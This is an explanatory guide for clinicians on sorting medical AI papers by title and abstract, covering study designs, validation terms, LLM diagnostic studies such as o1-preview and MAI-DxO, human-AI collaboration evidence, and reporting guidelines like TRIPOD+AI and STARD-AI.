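# How clinicians can sort new medical AI papers by title and abstract

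## What are medical AI papers about, and why sort them by title and abstract?

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that normally requires a clinician's judgement, such as finding a tumour on a scan, estimating a patient's risk or answering a medical question. Most of it uses machine learning, in which a program derives rules from many past cases instead of developers writing them. Both general medical journals and technical journals now publish studies of this software, far more than a clinician has time to read. Clinicians can triage these papers by deciding from the title and abstract alone whether to skip a paper, save it for later or read it in full.

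### Image readers, prediction models and language models

Most medical AI that clinicians meet in journals falls into three kinds. The first kind, image readers, marks or grades what is on a scan, photograph or tissue slide. Software that reads screening mammograms alongside a radiologist is a typical example. This kind has gone furthest commercially. Of the 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by December 2025, 1,039 were for radiology, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI.

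Prediction models mostly work from the health record. A prediction model is a formula or algorithm that estimates the chance that a patient has a condition now or will have an outcome later. COMPOSER, a model in use at UC San Diego Health, follows more than 150 variables per patient and warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline on how to report studies of prediction models, gives the Framingham risk score for cardiovascular disease and FRAX for fractures as well-known examples, so many clinicians have used prediction models for years without thinking of them as AI. Machine-learning models are harder for a reader to check than traditional risk scores, because they usually can't be reduced to an equation and sometimes it is unclear even which patient characteristics went into them.

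Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind chatbots, are AI systems that are trained on text and answer in ordinary language. In a typical study, researchers gave OpenAI's o1-preview, which newer models have since replaced, written cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and checked whether its suggestions included the right diagnosis. LLM studies outside diagnosis cover tools that write clinic notes from recorded conversations or explain laboratory results to patients in plain words.

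The balance between the kinds is shifting. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of papers from 2024, examined 1,551 papers that the review's software had classed as mature research. Images were still the most common material (903 papers), but 525 papers used text. LLMs (479 papers) had overtaken the deep learning models (372) that image reading had mostly relied on.

### How many papers there are

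Lahat, Berick and colleagues (2025), in *AIAIAI*, counted AI papers in the top 50 medical journals. They found about 500 in 2014 and more than 1,000 in 2022. AI papers rose from 2.5% of all papers in those journals in 2014 to over 6% in the first half of 2024. These figures are rough because ChatGPT classified the papers, the researchers checked only 20 articles, and the automated search returned nothing from several journals, including *JAMA*. The upward trend is hardly in doubt, though, and these are the journals a clinician is most likely to see.

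Broader counts cover later years and show faster growth. Stanford HAI found 1,311 medical AI publications in PubMed Central for 2021, 3,000 for 2024 and 5,477 for 2025, an increase of more than 80% from 2024 to 2025.

The total depends heavily on the search. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* reports 28,180 papers for 2024, compared with Stanford's 3,000, from a PubMed search for "machine learning" or "artificial intelligence" limited to English-language studies of humans. The larger figure is probably closer to what a clinician would call the AI literature. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, lists 38,791 English-language articles on AI and medicine with a US author for 2019 to 2024 and estimates that they make up 21% of the world's output. That implies about 185,000 articles worldwide in six years, or about 31,000 a year.

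Very few of these papers describe something a doctor could use. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* started from 296,499 articles on AI models published between 1998 and 2024. Software filters picked out 6,188 about models meant to support clinical decisions, and 510 of those had tested the model in a real clinical setting. Such filters wrongly include some papers and exclude others, but even if the true number were several times 510, a clinician who skipped most AI papers would usually be right to do so.

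Clinicians who follow only one specialty still have many papers to sort. *Artificial Intelligence in Image Assisted Radiation Oncology* counts 451 papers on AI in radiotherapy for 2025, more than one a day. Even on a topic as narrow as AI in bone metastasis, *Mapping the evolution of artificial intelligence applications in bone metastasis* counts 101 papers in 2025 and another 74 by 26 June 2026.

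*What do evidence-based secondary journals tell us* (2004) brings together surveys that put clinicians' reading time at about three to four hours a week, with little difference between disciplines or countries. AI is only a small part of what they have to follow in that time. *Trial Files* cites estimates that roughly 140 randomised trials and 80 systematic reviews are published every day across medicine.

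### Why the abstract carries so much weight

A 2009 analysis of the logs of PubMed, the main search engine for medical papers, found that users opened 67.1 million abstracts and 27.6 million full texts in March 2008, a ratio of 2.4 to 1. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of how LLMs handle spin (reporting that makes a result look better than the data support), cites this ratio as a fact about clinicians. But the logs covered all users and did not record their professions, so the ratio was not measured for clinicians specifically. About a fifth of a sample of searches named a gene or protein, which suggests that many users were laboratory scientists.

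Clinicians seem to open abstracts a little over twice as often as full texts. Hoogendam, Stalenhoef and colleagues (2008), in *Analysis of queries sent to PubMed at the point of care*, built a copy of the PubMed search page at a Dutch teaching hospital and recorded how 94 internists and residents used it between October 2005 and January 2007. The doctors sent 3,205 queries about problems with their own patients. They opened an abstract after 31% of the queries and a full text after 14%. They also did much of their sorting before opening an abstract, looking at no more than the first ten titles for 82% of queries.

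Both sets of data are nearly twenty years old, and a doctor searching today may well start with an AI tool. Newer evidence is more limited but agrees with the older data. *Reading habits of medical practitioners*, a survey of young doctors in Pakistan, found that the most common way of reading an article was to read the abstract and the conclusion.

Part of the reason is cost, since many full papers sit behind paywalls while their abstracts are free. *In an Age of Open Access to Research Policies* (2015) compared physicians in a month when they could open any research article with a month when they could open only the free ones. With complete access, they viewed an average of 11.7 abstracts instead of 7.0 and clicked through to 9.8 articles instead of 4.7. The exact figures are unreliable because they come from only 37 physicians for abstracts and 29 for articles. But clicks that ended at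 a paywall still counted, so the drop in clicks suggests that physicians who kept meeting paywalls tried less often.

Many readers, then, read only the abstract of a paper and act on it. Yun and colleagues cite earlier research in which the abstract alone was enough to change most clinicians' decisions about care. Triage can therefore affect patient care as well as what a clinician reads next. A clinician who sees "reduces missed cancers" in an abstract may accept the claim without reading the rest of the paper.

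### The three results of triage and its two errors

A clinician who skips a paper gives it no further attention and should also not rely on its conclusion, which is harder than it sounds for the reason just given. Saving suits a paper that could matter later, such as one on a promising sepsis model that its developers have tried only on their own hospital's records. If the model is any good, a stronger study should follow, and the saved abstract makes that study easier to recognise. Reading in full is for papers that might change what the clinician does or what the department buys or switches off.

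A clinician triaging papers can make two mistakes, reading a useless paper in full or skipping one that should have changed practice.

Wasted reading is the easier error to notice and measure. Hoogendam and colleagues cite an average of 30 minutes to find an answer through PubMed and appraise the literature behind it. A clinician who reads for three to four hours a week could therefore do six to eight such appraisals across all subjects, and two poor choices would use up a quarter to a third of that time.

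Missing a paper has no immediate effect, and the clinician may never learn of it, but the harm falls on patients. Suppose a ward relies on a sepsis alert built into its record system, and a new study finds that the same alert missed most of the patients who developed sepsis. A doctor who skips that paper because "another sepsis model" sounds dull will keep trusting the system when it shows no alert.

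Reducing one of these two errors increases the other. A reader who opens a paper only when the abstract is outstanding will waste little time but miss more. The right balance depends on the reader. Because so few AI papers reach a clinical setting, it makes sense to be strict by default and lenient about tools that one's own hospital already runs or is thinking of buying. Being able to save a paper for later makes the choice somewhat easier, but only for readers who go back to what they saved.

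### The basic terms, with one sepsis model as the example

An abstract is short because it leaves a dozen or so technical words unexplained. Most of them can be explained with a single example model. Suppose a hospital wants a program that monitors inpatients' records and warns staff when someone is likely to develop sepsis within the next day.

The developers begin with the records of past patients, some of whom developed sepsis. From these training data, the program works out which patterns of pulse, temperature and blood results tend to come before sepsis. The developers then use separate records, the test data, to check whether it has learned anything useful. Collins and colleagues require that no patient appear in both sets, and that the test patients resemble the people the hospital intends to use the program for. If the sets overlap, the program can score well by having memorised its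 cases.

In some papers, "validation data" means the test data. In others, particularly those by machine-learning researchers, it means records the developers used to adjust the model's settings, so a good result on those records does not count as an independent test.

Internal validation means testing a model on patients from the same population used to build it. The simplest method is to set aside part of the hospital's records at the start. Two other methods are cross-validation, which repeats the split several times so that every patient is in the test group at some point, and bootstrapping, which draws many random samples from the same records.

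External validation means testing the finished model on patients from other places, such as a hospital in another city for the sepsis model. A weaker form uses patients from a later period, such as next year's patients on the same wards. Testing elsewhere matters because a model can learn patterns that depend on one hospital's habits. If doctors at the first hospital order a lactate test only when they already suspect sepsis, the model may learn to predict sepsis from the order, which won't work at a hospital that tests everyone.

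Even a model that passes its tests has been shown to work only in the places where it was tested. Collins and colleagues write that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model" and prefer the word "evaluation", though most abstracts still use "validation".

To score the model, the researchers also need a reference standard, which is the test or judgement they treat as the correct answer about who had sepsis. For some conditions the standard is fairly reliable, such as a biopsy for cancer. Sepsis has no single decisive test, so one team may use the diagnosis codes in the discharge record, another may use a rule that combines organ function with antibiotic orders, and a third may have doctors reread the charts. Each method picks out a somewhat different group of patients, so two sepsis models with the same published accuracy may have been scored against different definitions of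 sepsis.

Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients with the outcome above those without it. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), also called the AUROC or the c statistic. For a model that predicts sepsis, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis was given a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

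Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match how often outcomes occur. If the model gives a hundred patients a risk of 10%, about ten of them should develop sepsis. A model can do well on discrimination and badly on calibration. If a programming error halved every risk the sepsis model produced, the order of the patients and the AUC would stay the same, but a doctor who acted on the percentages would undertreat patients.

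On a ward, the model usually sounds an alarm when a patient's risk exceeds a threshold someone has chosen, rather than stating a percentage. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it doesn't flag. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity, so neither figure means much without the other. The nurse who answers the alarm wants to know how many of the flagged patients have sepsis. That share is the positive predictive value, and it depends on how common sepsis is on the ward as well as on the model.

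## What kind of study is it, and what can that design show?

Researchers can test the same sepsis model on written cases, old records or patients in a ward, and the same score means something different in each setting. A study's design limits what its results can support, so it helps to identify the design before reading the numbers. The title often indicates the design, and if it doesn't, a phrase in the methods part of the abstract usually does.

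The table lists the main designs in order of how much a clinician can learn from them about patient care. The order is approximate, because a careful test on old records from ten hospitals can be more informative than a careless before-and-after study in one.

| Design | Words that reveal it | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | "licensing examination", "board-style questions", "multiple-choice" | The model can give the agreed answer to a set question |
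| Vignette study | "vignettes", "simulated cases", "case reports", "clinicopathological conference" | The model can reason from a case that someone has written up |
| Model development with internal validation | "we developed", "derivation cohort", "cross-validation", "held-out test set" | The model can predict the outcome in the population that supplied the data |
| External validation on stored data | "external validation", "independent dataset", "retrospective cohort" | The finished model also works on past patients from another place or period |
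| Comparison with clinicians on selected cases | "reader study", "versus radiologists", "non-inferior to", "outperformed physicians" | How AI and clinicians score on the same cases under the study's rules |
| Prospective study, AI output hidden | "silent mode", "shadow mode", "silent trial" | How accurate the model is on patients as they arrive |
| Prospective study, AI output shown | "deployed", "implementation", "integrated into the workflow" | Whether staff use the tool, and what they do with it |
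| Before-and-after study | "pre-post", "before and after implementation", "interrupted time series" | Whether results changed when the tool came in |
| Randomised trial | "randomised", "cluster-randomised", "stepped-wedge" | Whether the tool caused a difference in whatever the trial measured |

### Exam questions and written cases

An exam question supplies all the facts needed to answer it and has one answer that examiners agree on. A high score shows that a model has the knowledge, or that the question was in its training data. *Performance of large language models in the Chinese National Medical Licensing Examinations*, a review, warns that most such questions may have been publicly available online. Small changes to the questions can also lower scores. Handler (2026), in *Clinical AI Has Boomed*, describes an experiment in which researchers altered multiple-choice questions so that the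 right option became "none of the other answers". The questions required the same medical reasoning, but accuracy dropped sharply across leading models, in some cases by more than a third.

A vignette study tests AI or clinicians on written cases instead of patients under care. The model usually has to propose a diagnosis or a plan in its own words, which is closer to clinical work than choosing from a list. But the case already supplies the history and examination findings, and its writer has kept those that matter and dropped most of the rest. A vignette study therefore can't show how well a model performs when the history is rambling or a blood result is missing. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* found that 21 of 31 studies used invented or curated cases, and cautioned that using such cases may overestimate performance.

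### Stored patient records

Papers on prediction models and image readers often report development with internal validation. A good result doesn't show that the model works anywhere else, or that anyone would benefit from its predictions. The word "multicentre" can mislead. If developers pool the records of five hospitals and set aside a random fifth of the records for testing, all five hospitals have contributed to the training data and the validation is still internal.

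External validation shows how well a model works at the other sites tested, and many models are less accurate there. It doesn't show how the model would perform in real time, because stored records are more complete than live ones. For example, the result of a blood sample taken at 8:00 may not arrive until 9:30. If the stored record lists that result under 8:00, the study gives the model information it would not have had on the ward at that time.

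When a study compares software with clinicians, researchers usually pick the cases, and they often include far more disease than a clinic would see. Half the mammograms in a reader study may show cancer, whereas fewer than one in a hundred do in screening. This makes the study quicker, but the results are a poor guide to how many false alarms the software would raise in a normal week. The clinicians may also lack things they normally rely on, such as earlier scans or a colleague's opinion.

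### Patients under care

In a silent-mode study, the model runs on current patients while staff can't see its output. This is the cleanest test of accuracy because the data are as late and incomplete as in routine care, and the predictions can't affect treatment. But since nobody acts on the predictions, the study can't show any benefit from using the model.

When staff can see the model's output, a study can show whether they respond to it, but accuracy becomes harder to measure. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert counts as a false alarm. Without a comparison group, the study also can't show whether patients did better than they would have without the model.

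Before-and-after studies provide a weak comparison because other things change too. A hospital that buys a sepsis alert may retrain its nurses in the same month, or may have bought the alert after an unusually bad year that was unlikely to be repeated. The alert can also change who counts as a case. Suppose 20 of 100 sepsis patients died in the year before the alert. If the alert leads doctors to record 50 more mild cases, and all of those patients survive, mortality falls from 20% to 13% even though the number of deaths is still 20.

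A randomised trial deals with these problems by assigning the tool at random. Some trials randomise individual patients, cluster-randomised trials randomise whole wards or hospitals, and stepped-wedge trials introduce the tool in one ward after another in random order. A trial shows an effect only on the outcomes it measured, in the places where it ran. For example, a trial that measured time to antibiotics does not show that fewer patients died.

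Two of the cue words in the table need checking. "Prospective" means only that the researchers planned the study before collecting the data. *Performance of large language models in delivering accurate and comprehensible patient information* describes itself as a prospective evaluation study, and it tested six chatbots on 50 written questions about heart disease.

"Randomised" doesn't always mean that patients were randomised. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, the researchers randomised 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, to work through written cases with or without AI. The abstract of *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) is harder to interpret, because it describes a randomised controlled trial of LLM-assisted care against usual care. According to *Artificial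 stupidity or logimorphism*, a commentary on the language of AI research, nine general cardiologists in this trial evaluated the clinical data of 107 patients with suspected heart muscle disease. Randomly assigned cardiologists assessed each patient both with and without the model. This design allows a fair comparison of the assessments, but because every patient was assessed both ways, it can't show which kind of assessment leads to better outcomes for patients.

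One paper can also contain several designs. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* has "development and validation study" in its subtitle, which usually means the study used only stored data. The paper describes tests of a stroke system on published case reports and on patients from other hospitals, followed by a prospective study in which twelve physicians judged cases with or without the system's help. Readers of such a paper have to check which design produced the result in the abstract's conclusion.

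### Which designs LLM papers use

Most papers on LLMs use the designs at the top of the table. For *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models*, a 2025 review in *JAMA*, Bedi and colleagues searched two databases and found 519 studies that evaluated LLMs in health care between January 2022 and February 2024. Three reviewers used keyword searches to sort the studies by data, task, measure and medical specialty.

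Only 5% of the studies used real patient data. The largest share, 44.5%, tested medical knowledge, for example with licensing exam questions, and another 19.5% tested diagnosis. Almost all (95.4%) used accuracy as the main measure. Just 1.2% looked at calibration and uncertainty, which matter to a doctor deciding whether to trust an answer.

A later and much larger count, *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026), identified 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,704 (37%) used exam-style tasks, 1,857 (40%) used simulated scenarios and 1,048 (23%) used real patient data. Only 19, about one in 240, were prospective randomised trials with real patient data.

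The difference between 5% and 23% doesn't show that the share with real patient data rose, because Chen and colleagues used an LLM to help with the review and the two teams may have defined "real patient data" differently. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, a review of a single specialty, did come close to the higher figure, finding real patient data in 45 of 187 studies (24%). In another 48, the reviewers could not tell from the paper where the data had come from. When an abstract about an LLM doesn't mention patients or their records, the safest guess is that the study used exam questions or written cases.

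### OpenAI's o1-preview

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) combined several of these designs in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. They tested o1-preview on five sets of written cases, then tested o1, the full version of the model, on the records of emergency patients. They had posted an earlier version of the paper online as *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024). The version *Science* published in April 2026 no longer has "superhuman" in its title, but they still state in the abstract that the model outperformed physicians in all experiments.

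The largest set of written cases was 143 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78.3% of them, and its first suggestion was right in 52%. On five vignettes about what to do next for a patient, the model's median score was 89%, compared with 34% for physicians using their usual resources. The physicians' scores came from an earlier study of the same five cases.

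Other results were less clear than the abstract suggests. On six diagnostic vignettes, the model scored a median of 97% and physicians 74%, but with so few cases the difference was not statistically significant. In a test designed to check for diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, the model did not list significantly more of them than physicians did.

The emergency experiment is the closest to practice. It used 76 patients from one Boston hospital and compared o1 with two experienced physicians at three points: on arrival, after the emergency doctor's assessment and on admission. Two other physicians scored the answers without knowing which came from the AI. On arrival, o1 gave the exact or a very close diagnosis for 67.1% of patients, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians. On admission, the figures were 81.6% for o1 and 78.9% and 69.7% for the physicians, so o1 led the better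 physician by only two patients.

A reader who sees only the abstract has to infer the design from the phrases "real-world study" and "randomly selected patients". Readers could easily take the second phrase to mean a randomised trial. But the study randomly selected which patients' records to include, whereas a trial would have randomly assigned which patients' doctors got the AI's advice. The abstract's call for prospective trials is a better clue, because it suggests that this study wasn't one.

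The design supports the conclusion that o1, given the text in the record, named the diagnosis more often than two physicians who read the same text. It doesn't show that patients would have been treated better. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and point out that emergency decisions often depend more on who needs treatment now and who can go home than on the exact diagnosis. One of them, Adam Rodman, made a stronger claim in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026): "It works for making diagnoses in the real world." The records were real, but the experiment used only their text, while a doctor at the bedside also sees how ill a patient looks.

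### Microsoft's MAI-DxO

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, reported a wider gap between AI and physicians. Their system, MAI-DxO, has one LLM simulate a panel of five doctors, including one who looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and another who objects to expensive tests. At its most accurate setting, it solved 85.5% of cases, while the 21 physicians in the study averaged 19.9%.

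Nori and colleagues also used puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, 304 of them, but changed the format. Each case began with two or three sentences about the patient. The AI or the physician then had to ask questions and order tests, and a second LLM released the findings one at a time. This is more realistic than reading a finished summary, and it let the team add up the cost of the tests.

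The physicians worked under conditions that few doctors would recognise:

- All 21 were generalists, 17 in primary care and four in hospitals. The cases spanned many specialties, and in practice a generalist would have referred many of these patients.
- They could not use search engines, LLMs or any other online source of medical information. Nori and colleagues imposed this rule because the published cases, with their answers, are online.
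- They typed their questions into a chat window and had instructions to finish as many cases as possible. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each.

The physicians also attempted only the 56 most recent cases, while the headline figure for the AI covers all 304. This difference probably did not favour the AI, which tended to do better on the 56. It matters more that the physicians were generalists working unaided from memory on some of the hardest published cases. Their score of 19.9% is therefore not an estimate of how often doctors get diagnoses right, and even under these conditions the best of the 21 reached 41%.

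Another limit is that none of the patients in the cases was healthy or had a trivial complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would diagnose a serious disease in someone who had none. In general practice, that error might matter more than missing a rare disease.

The abstract states that the cases were "diagnostically challenging" and that the physicians were generalists. That is enough to identify the design and to see that the "four times higher" accuracy applies to hard cases. The abstract doesn't mention that the doctors were barred from looking things up, so someone who reads only the abstract can't see how the study handicapped them.

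### The case for studies on written cases

The most obvious advantage of these studies is speed. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and Brodeur and colleagues had their first results online that December. The journal version didn't appear until April 2026, and in it they note that newer models had replaced the one they tested. A trial that had to recruit patients and follow them up would have taken even longer. In *Large language models in medicine*, Omar, Nadkarni and colleagues (2024) discuss the difficulty of running trials on models that change so fast. They found 27 clinical trials of LLMs, only five of which had been published.

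Written cases also let researchers compare models under the same conditions. Nori and colleagues ran more than a dozen models from several companies on the same cases with the same instructions, which no hospital could do with its patients. Brodeur and colleagues could compare o1-preview with the older GPT-4 because an earlier study had tested GPT-4 on 70 of their cases. The newer model reached the exact or a very close diagnosis in 88.6% of those cases, and GPT-4 did so in 72.9%. Cases can also be written to suit local needs. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, compared five LLMs with Kenyan clinicians on 507 locally written cases. Physicians rated all the answers on one scale without knowing the source of each.

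Wrong answers in a vignette study don't harm patients, and a model that does badly can be dropped before anyone uses it with patients. A poor result in such a study is therefore often more informative than a good one. For a clinician, a good result is usually a reason to save the paper.

### AI alone, clinician alone and clinician with AI

Both of these studies compared AI working alone with clinicians working without it. In most hospitals, a clinician would see the AI's answer and then decide. The result of that third condition can't be worked out from the other two.

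Suppose that in 100 cases the AI alone is right in 90 and a doctor alone in 75, and that they are never both wrong. They then agree on the right answer in 65 cases and disagree in 35. With the AI's help, a doctor who always recognised the right answer would get all 100 cases right. A doctor who ignored the AI would still get 75, and one who chose the wrong answer in every disagreement would get 65. The separate scores of 90 and 75 are the same in all three situations, so they can't show how well a doctor would do with the AI's help.

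*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomised 50 physicians to work on up to six vignettes with either GPT-4 and their usual resources or their usual resources only. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. An abstract that gave only the last figure would have suggested a large benefit from giving doctors the tool, but the trial found no clear benefit. One possible reason GPT-4 scored higher alone than physicians did with it is that the researchers had refined their instructions to it over several rounds, while the physicians had to write their own.

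A study's result can depend on how the tool is set up. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with a version of GPT-4 that gave its own opinion, compared it with the clinician's and pointed out where they differed. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it went second, against 75% with conventional resources. The task matters as well. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians were randomised to work through vignettes about treatment decisions with or without GPT-4, and those with GPT-4 scored higher. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* puts the gain at 6.5 percentage points and the extra time at about two minutes per case.

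The gap can be far larger when the user has no medical training. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK everyday medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong. Three LLMs working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same LLMs did so in fewer than 34.5%, and did worse than people who used a web search or any other method they chose. Many LLM users left out important symptoms, and many missed the right suggestion when the LLM made it. The study used older models, such as GPT-4o, and newer ones may ask better questions. But the models' exam scores barely predicted how well people did with them.

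*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* cites a review of 106 experiments, not all of them medical, in which people with AI did better than people without it in 85%. On average, though, people with AI did slightly worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The medical evidence on LLMs is much thinner. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible studies, only two of which could be combined to estimate the effect on diagnostic accuracy. The result was too imprecise to rule out either a large benefit or serious harm.

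An abstract's wording usually shows whether the study tested AI alone or a clinician using AI. "Standalone", "autonomous" and "outperformed physicians" suggest the first, while "AI-assisted", "with and without AI" and "decision support" suggest the second. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, which covers 140 studies, found that even when clinicians used AI, most studies measured short-term performance on a task instead of what happened to patients.

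## What should the title and abstract report?

A clinician can recognise a study's design and judge its result only if the abstract includes the relevant facts. A reporting guideline is an agreed list of what a paper of a given type should state, so readers know which facts to expect. Researchers usually write one by collecting possible items and asking a large group of experts to vote on them. For TRIPOD+AI, Collins and colleagues began with 65 items and held two rounds of voting, the second with 200 people from 27 countries. They settled the final 27 items after a meeting that included members of the public.

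### Which guideline fits which design

Five guidelines cover most of the AI papers a clinician will meet.

| Guideline | Type of study | Typical designs |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Development or evaluation of a prediction model | Internal validation, external validation, silent mode |
| STARD-AI | Diagnostic accuracy of an AI test | Image reader compared with a reference standard |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Development, tuning or evaluation of an LLM | Exam questions, vignettes, tests on patient records |
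| DECIDE-AI | Early evaluation of decision support in live care | Small prospective study in which staff see the output |
| CONSORT-AI | Randomised trial of an AI tool | Trials that randomise patients, clinicians or wards |

TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI overlap. For example, software that estimates the chance of pneumonia from a chest X-ray is both a prediction model and a diagnostic test. As a rule of thumb, TRIPOD+AI fits better when the software estimates each patient's risk, and STARD-AI when the main results are sensitivity and specificity. Researchers may also follow CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging.

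Reporting guidelines cover trials of chatbots less well. In *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026) point out that none of the generative AI guidelines they reviewed is meant for randomised trials, including TRIPOD-LLM, which covers matters such as tuning, prompts and updates. These trials therefore still fall under CONSORT-AI, which was published in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. For prediction models, *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025, in print since March 2026) adds a way to score how fully a paper follows TRIPOD+AI.

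### The 13 items of TRIPOD+AI for Abstracts

TRIPOD+AI has a separate 13-item checklist for abstracts. Items 1 to 3 cover what the study is about. The title should show that the study develops or evaluates a prediction model, and name the target population and the outcome. "Machine learning for early sepsis" gives only the outcome, whereas "External validation of a model to predict sepsis in adult inpatients" gives all three. The abstract should add the healthcare context and the reason for the study, because readers need both to tell what decision the model is supposed to help with.

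The abstract should also state whether the researchers developed a model, evaluated one or did both. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether a good result comes from the developers' own data or from somewhere new. *Machine Learning–Based Prognostic Models for Functional Outcomes in Spinal Cord Injury*, a review of 19 studies, found five that did not make clear which of these they had done.

Items 4 and 5 are the source of the data, the rules for including patients and the setting. Without them, clinicians can't judge whether the patients resemble their own. A sepsis model from an intensive care unit, where nurses record the pulse continuously, may have too few readings to use on a ward where they record it three times a day.

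Item 6 is the outcome and, for a model that predicts the future, how far ahead it predicts. "Predicts sepsis" could mean a warning six hours before anyone suspects an infection or a forecast made at admission for the whole stay. A nurse could act on the warning but would have trouble knowing what to do with the forecast.

Items 7 and 10 apply only when the researchers developed the model. The abstract should then name the type of model, summarise how they built it and tested it internally, and summarise the predictors (the patient characteristics the model uses). Without knowing the predictors, a reader can't tell whether the hospital collects them, or whether one of them, such as a test order, shows only that doctors already suspected sepsis.

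Items 8, 9 and 11 cover the performance measures, the numbers of patients and outcome events, and the estimates with confidence intervals. The number of events is easy to overlook. Suppose a sepsis model flagged 90% of cases in a study of 20,000 admissions. If only 60 patients had sepsis, the model flagged 54 of them, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 95%. If the abstract gives only the number of admissions, the result looks far more precise than it is.

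Item 12 is an overall interpretation. Readers can most easily do without this item, because they can interpret the figures themselves if they have them, and it is also the most open to spin. Item 13 is the registration number and the name of the registry. Without these, readers can't quickly look up what the researchers planned and check whether they changed the outcome along the way or tried ten models and reported the best.

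Missing data, limitations, funding, fairness between groups of patients and access to the code are important, but they are on the 27-item checklist for the full paper, not the list for abstracts. Leaving them out of an abstract is not a flaw.

### What changes for diagnostic studies and trials

Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, added 18 new or modified items to STARD 2015, the general guideline for studies of diagnostic tests. Under STARD 2015, the title or abstract should identify the paper as a study of diagnostic accuracy by naming at least one measure, such as sensitivity or AUC. A companion list from 2017, STARD for Abstracts, sets out what else the abstract should contain. McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor (2022), in *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies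 in Pathology Abstracts*, reproduce its 11 items:

- a measure of accuracy that identifies the type of study
- the objectives
- whether data collection was prospective or retrospective
- the eligibility criteria and the setting
- whether the patients were a consecutive, random or convenience series
- the test under study and the reference standard
- the numbers with and without the condition
- the accuracy estimates and their precision
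- a general interpretation
- the implications for practice, including the intended use of the test
- the registration number and registry

Much of this matches the TRIPOD+AI list, but patient selection and the reference standard deserve extra attention in studies of AI that reads medical images. A consecutive series takes every eligible patient in turn, including those with blurred scans and ambiguous findings, while a convenience series takes whoever was easy to include and may leave out these harder cases. The reference standard may be a biopsy or only a single radiologist's reading of the same scan.

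*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) added 14 items to CONSORT 2010, the general guideline for reporting randomised trials. Two of them cover the title and abstract. Authors should say that the intervention involves AI and specify the type of model, with a broad term such as "machine learning" in the title and the technical name in the abstract. They should also state the intended use, meaning the tool's purpose and the disease. A reader who learns only that a trial tested "AI for mammography" doesn't know whether the software replaced a radiologist, checked the radiologist's work or set the order in which scans were read.

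These two items add to what any trial abstract should contain. The title should identify the study as randomised, and the general list for trial abstracts includes blinding, harms, funding, registration and the numbers of participants randomised and analysed. The title and abstract don't have to give the version of the AI. Authors should report it in the methods section of the full paper, but many don't.

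### How closely authors follow the guidelines

McGenity and colleagues searched 3,488 abstracts from two international pathology conferences held in 2019, found 51 on the diagnostic accuracy of AI, and scored them against the STARD for Abstracts checklist. The average abstract contained 5.8 of the 11 items. All 51 stated an objective and a measure of accuracy, but only nine adequately described the eligibility criteria and setting, and only eight gave the precision of their estimates. Sixteen did not describe both the AI test and the reference standard, so readers could not tell what "accurate" meant. Conference abstracts are often rougher than journal abstracts, and neither conference had asked for the checklist.

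Journal abstracts have similar gaps. *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality* (Singh, 2025) compared 214 abstracts on AI prediction models in orthopaedics from the 18 months before TRIPOD+AI with 308 from the 18 months after. Nearly all abstracts in both periods named a performance measure. Confidence intervals appeared in 19% before and 17% after, and a registration number appeared in about 1% throughout. The number of outcome events appeared in 36% of the earlier abstracts and 44% of the later ones, a rise that could be due to chance. None of the 522 abstracts met all four items that Singh checked. Singh rated the abstracts alone, and researchers had probably written many of the later papers before the guideline came out, so the comparison is a weak test of TRIPOD+AI but better evidence of what readers can expect to find in an abstract today.

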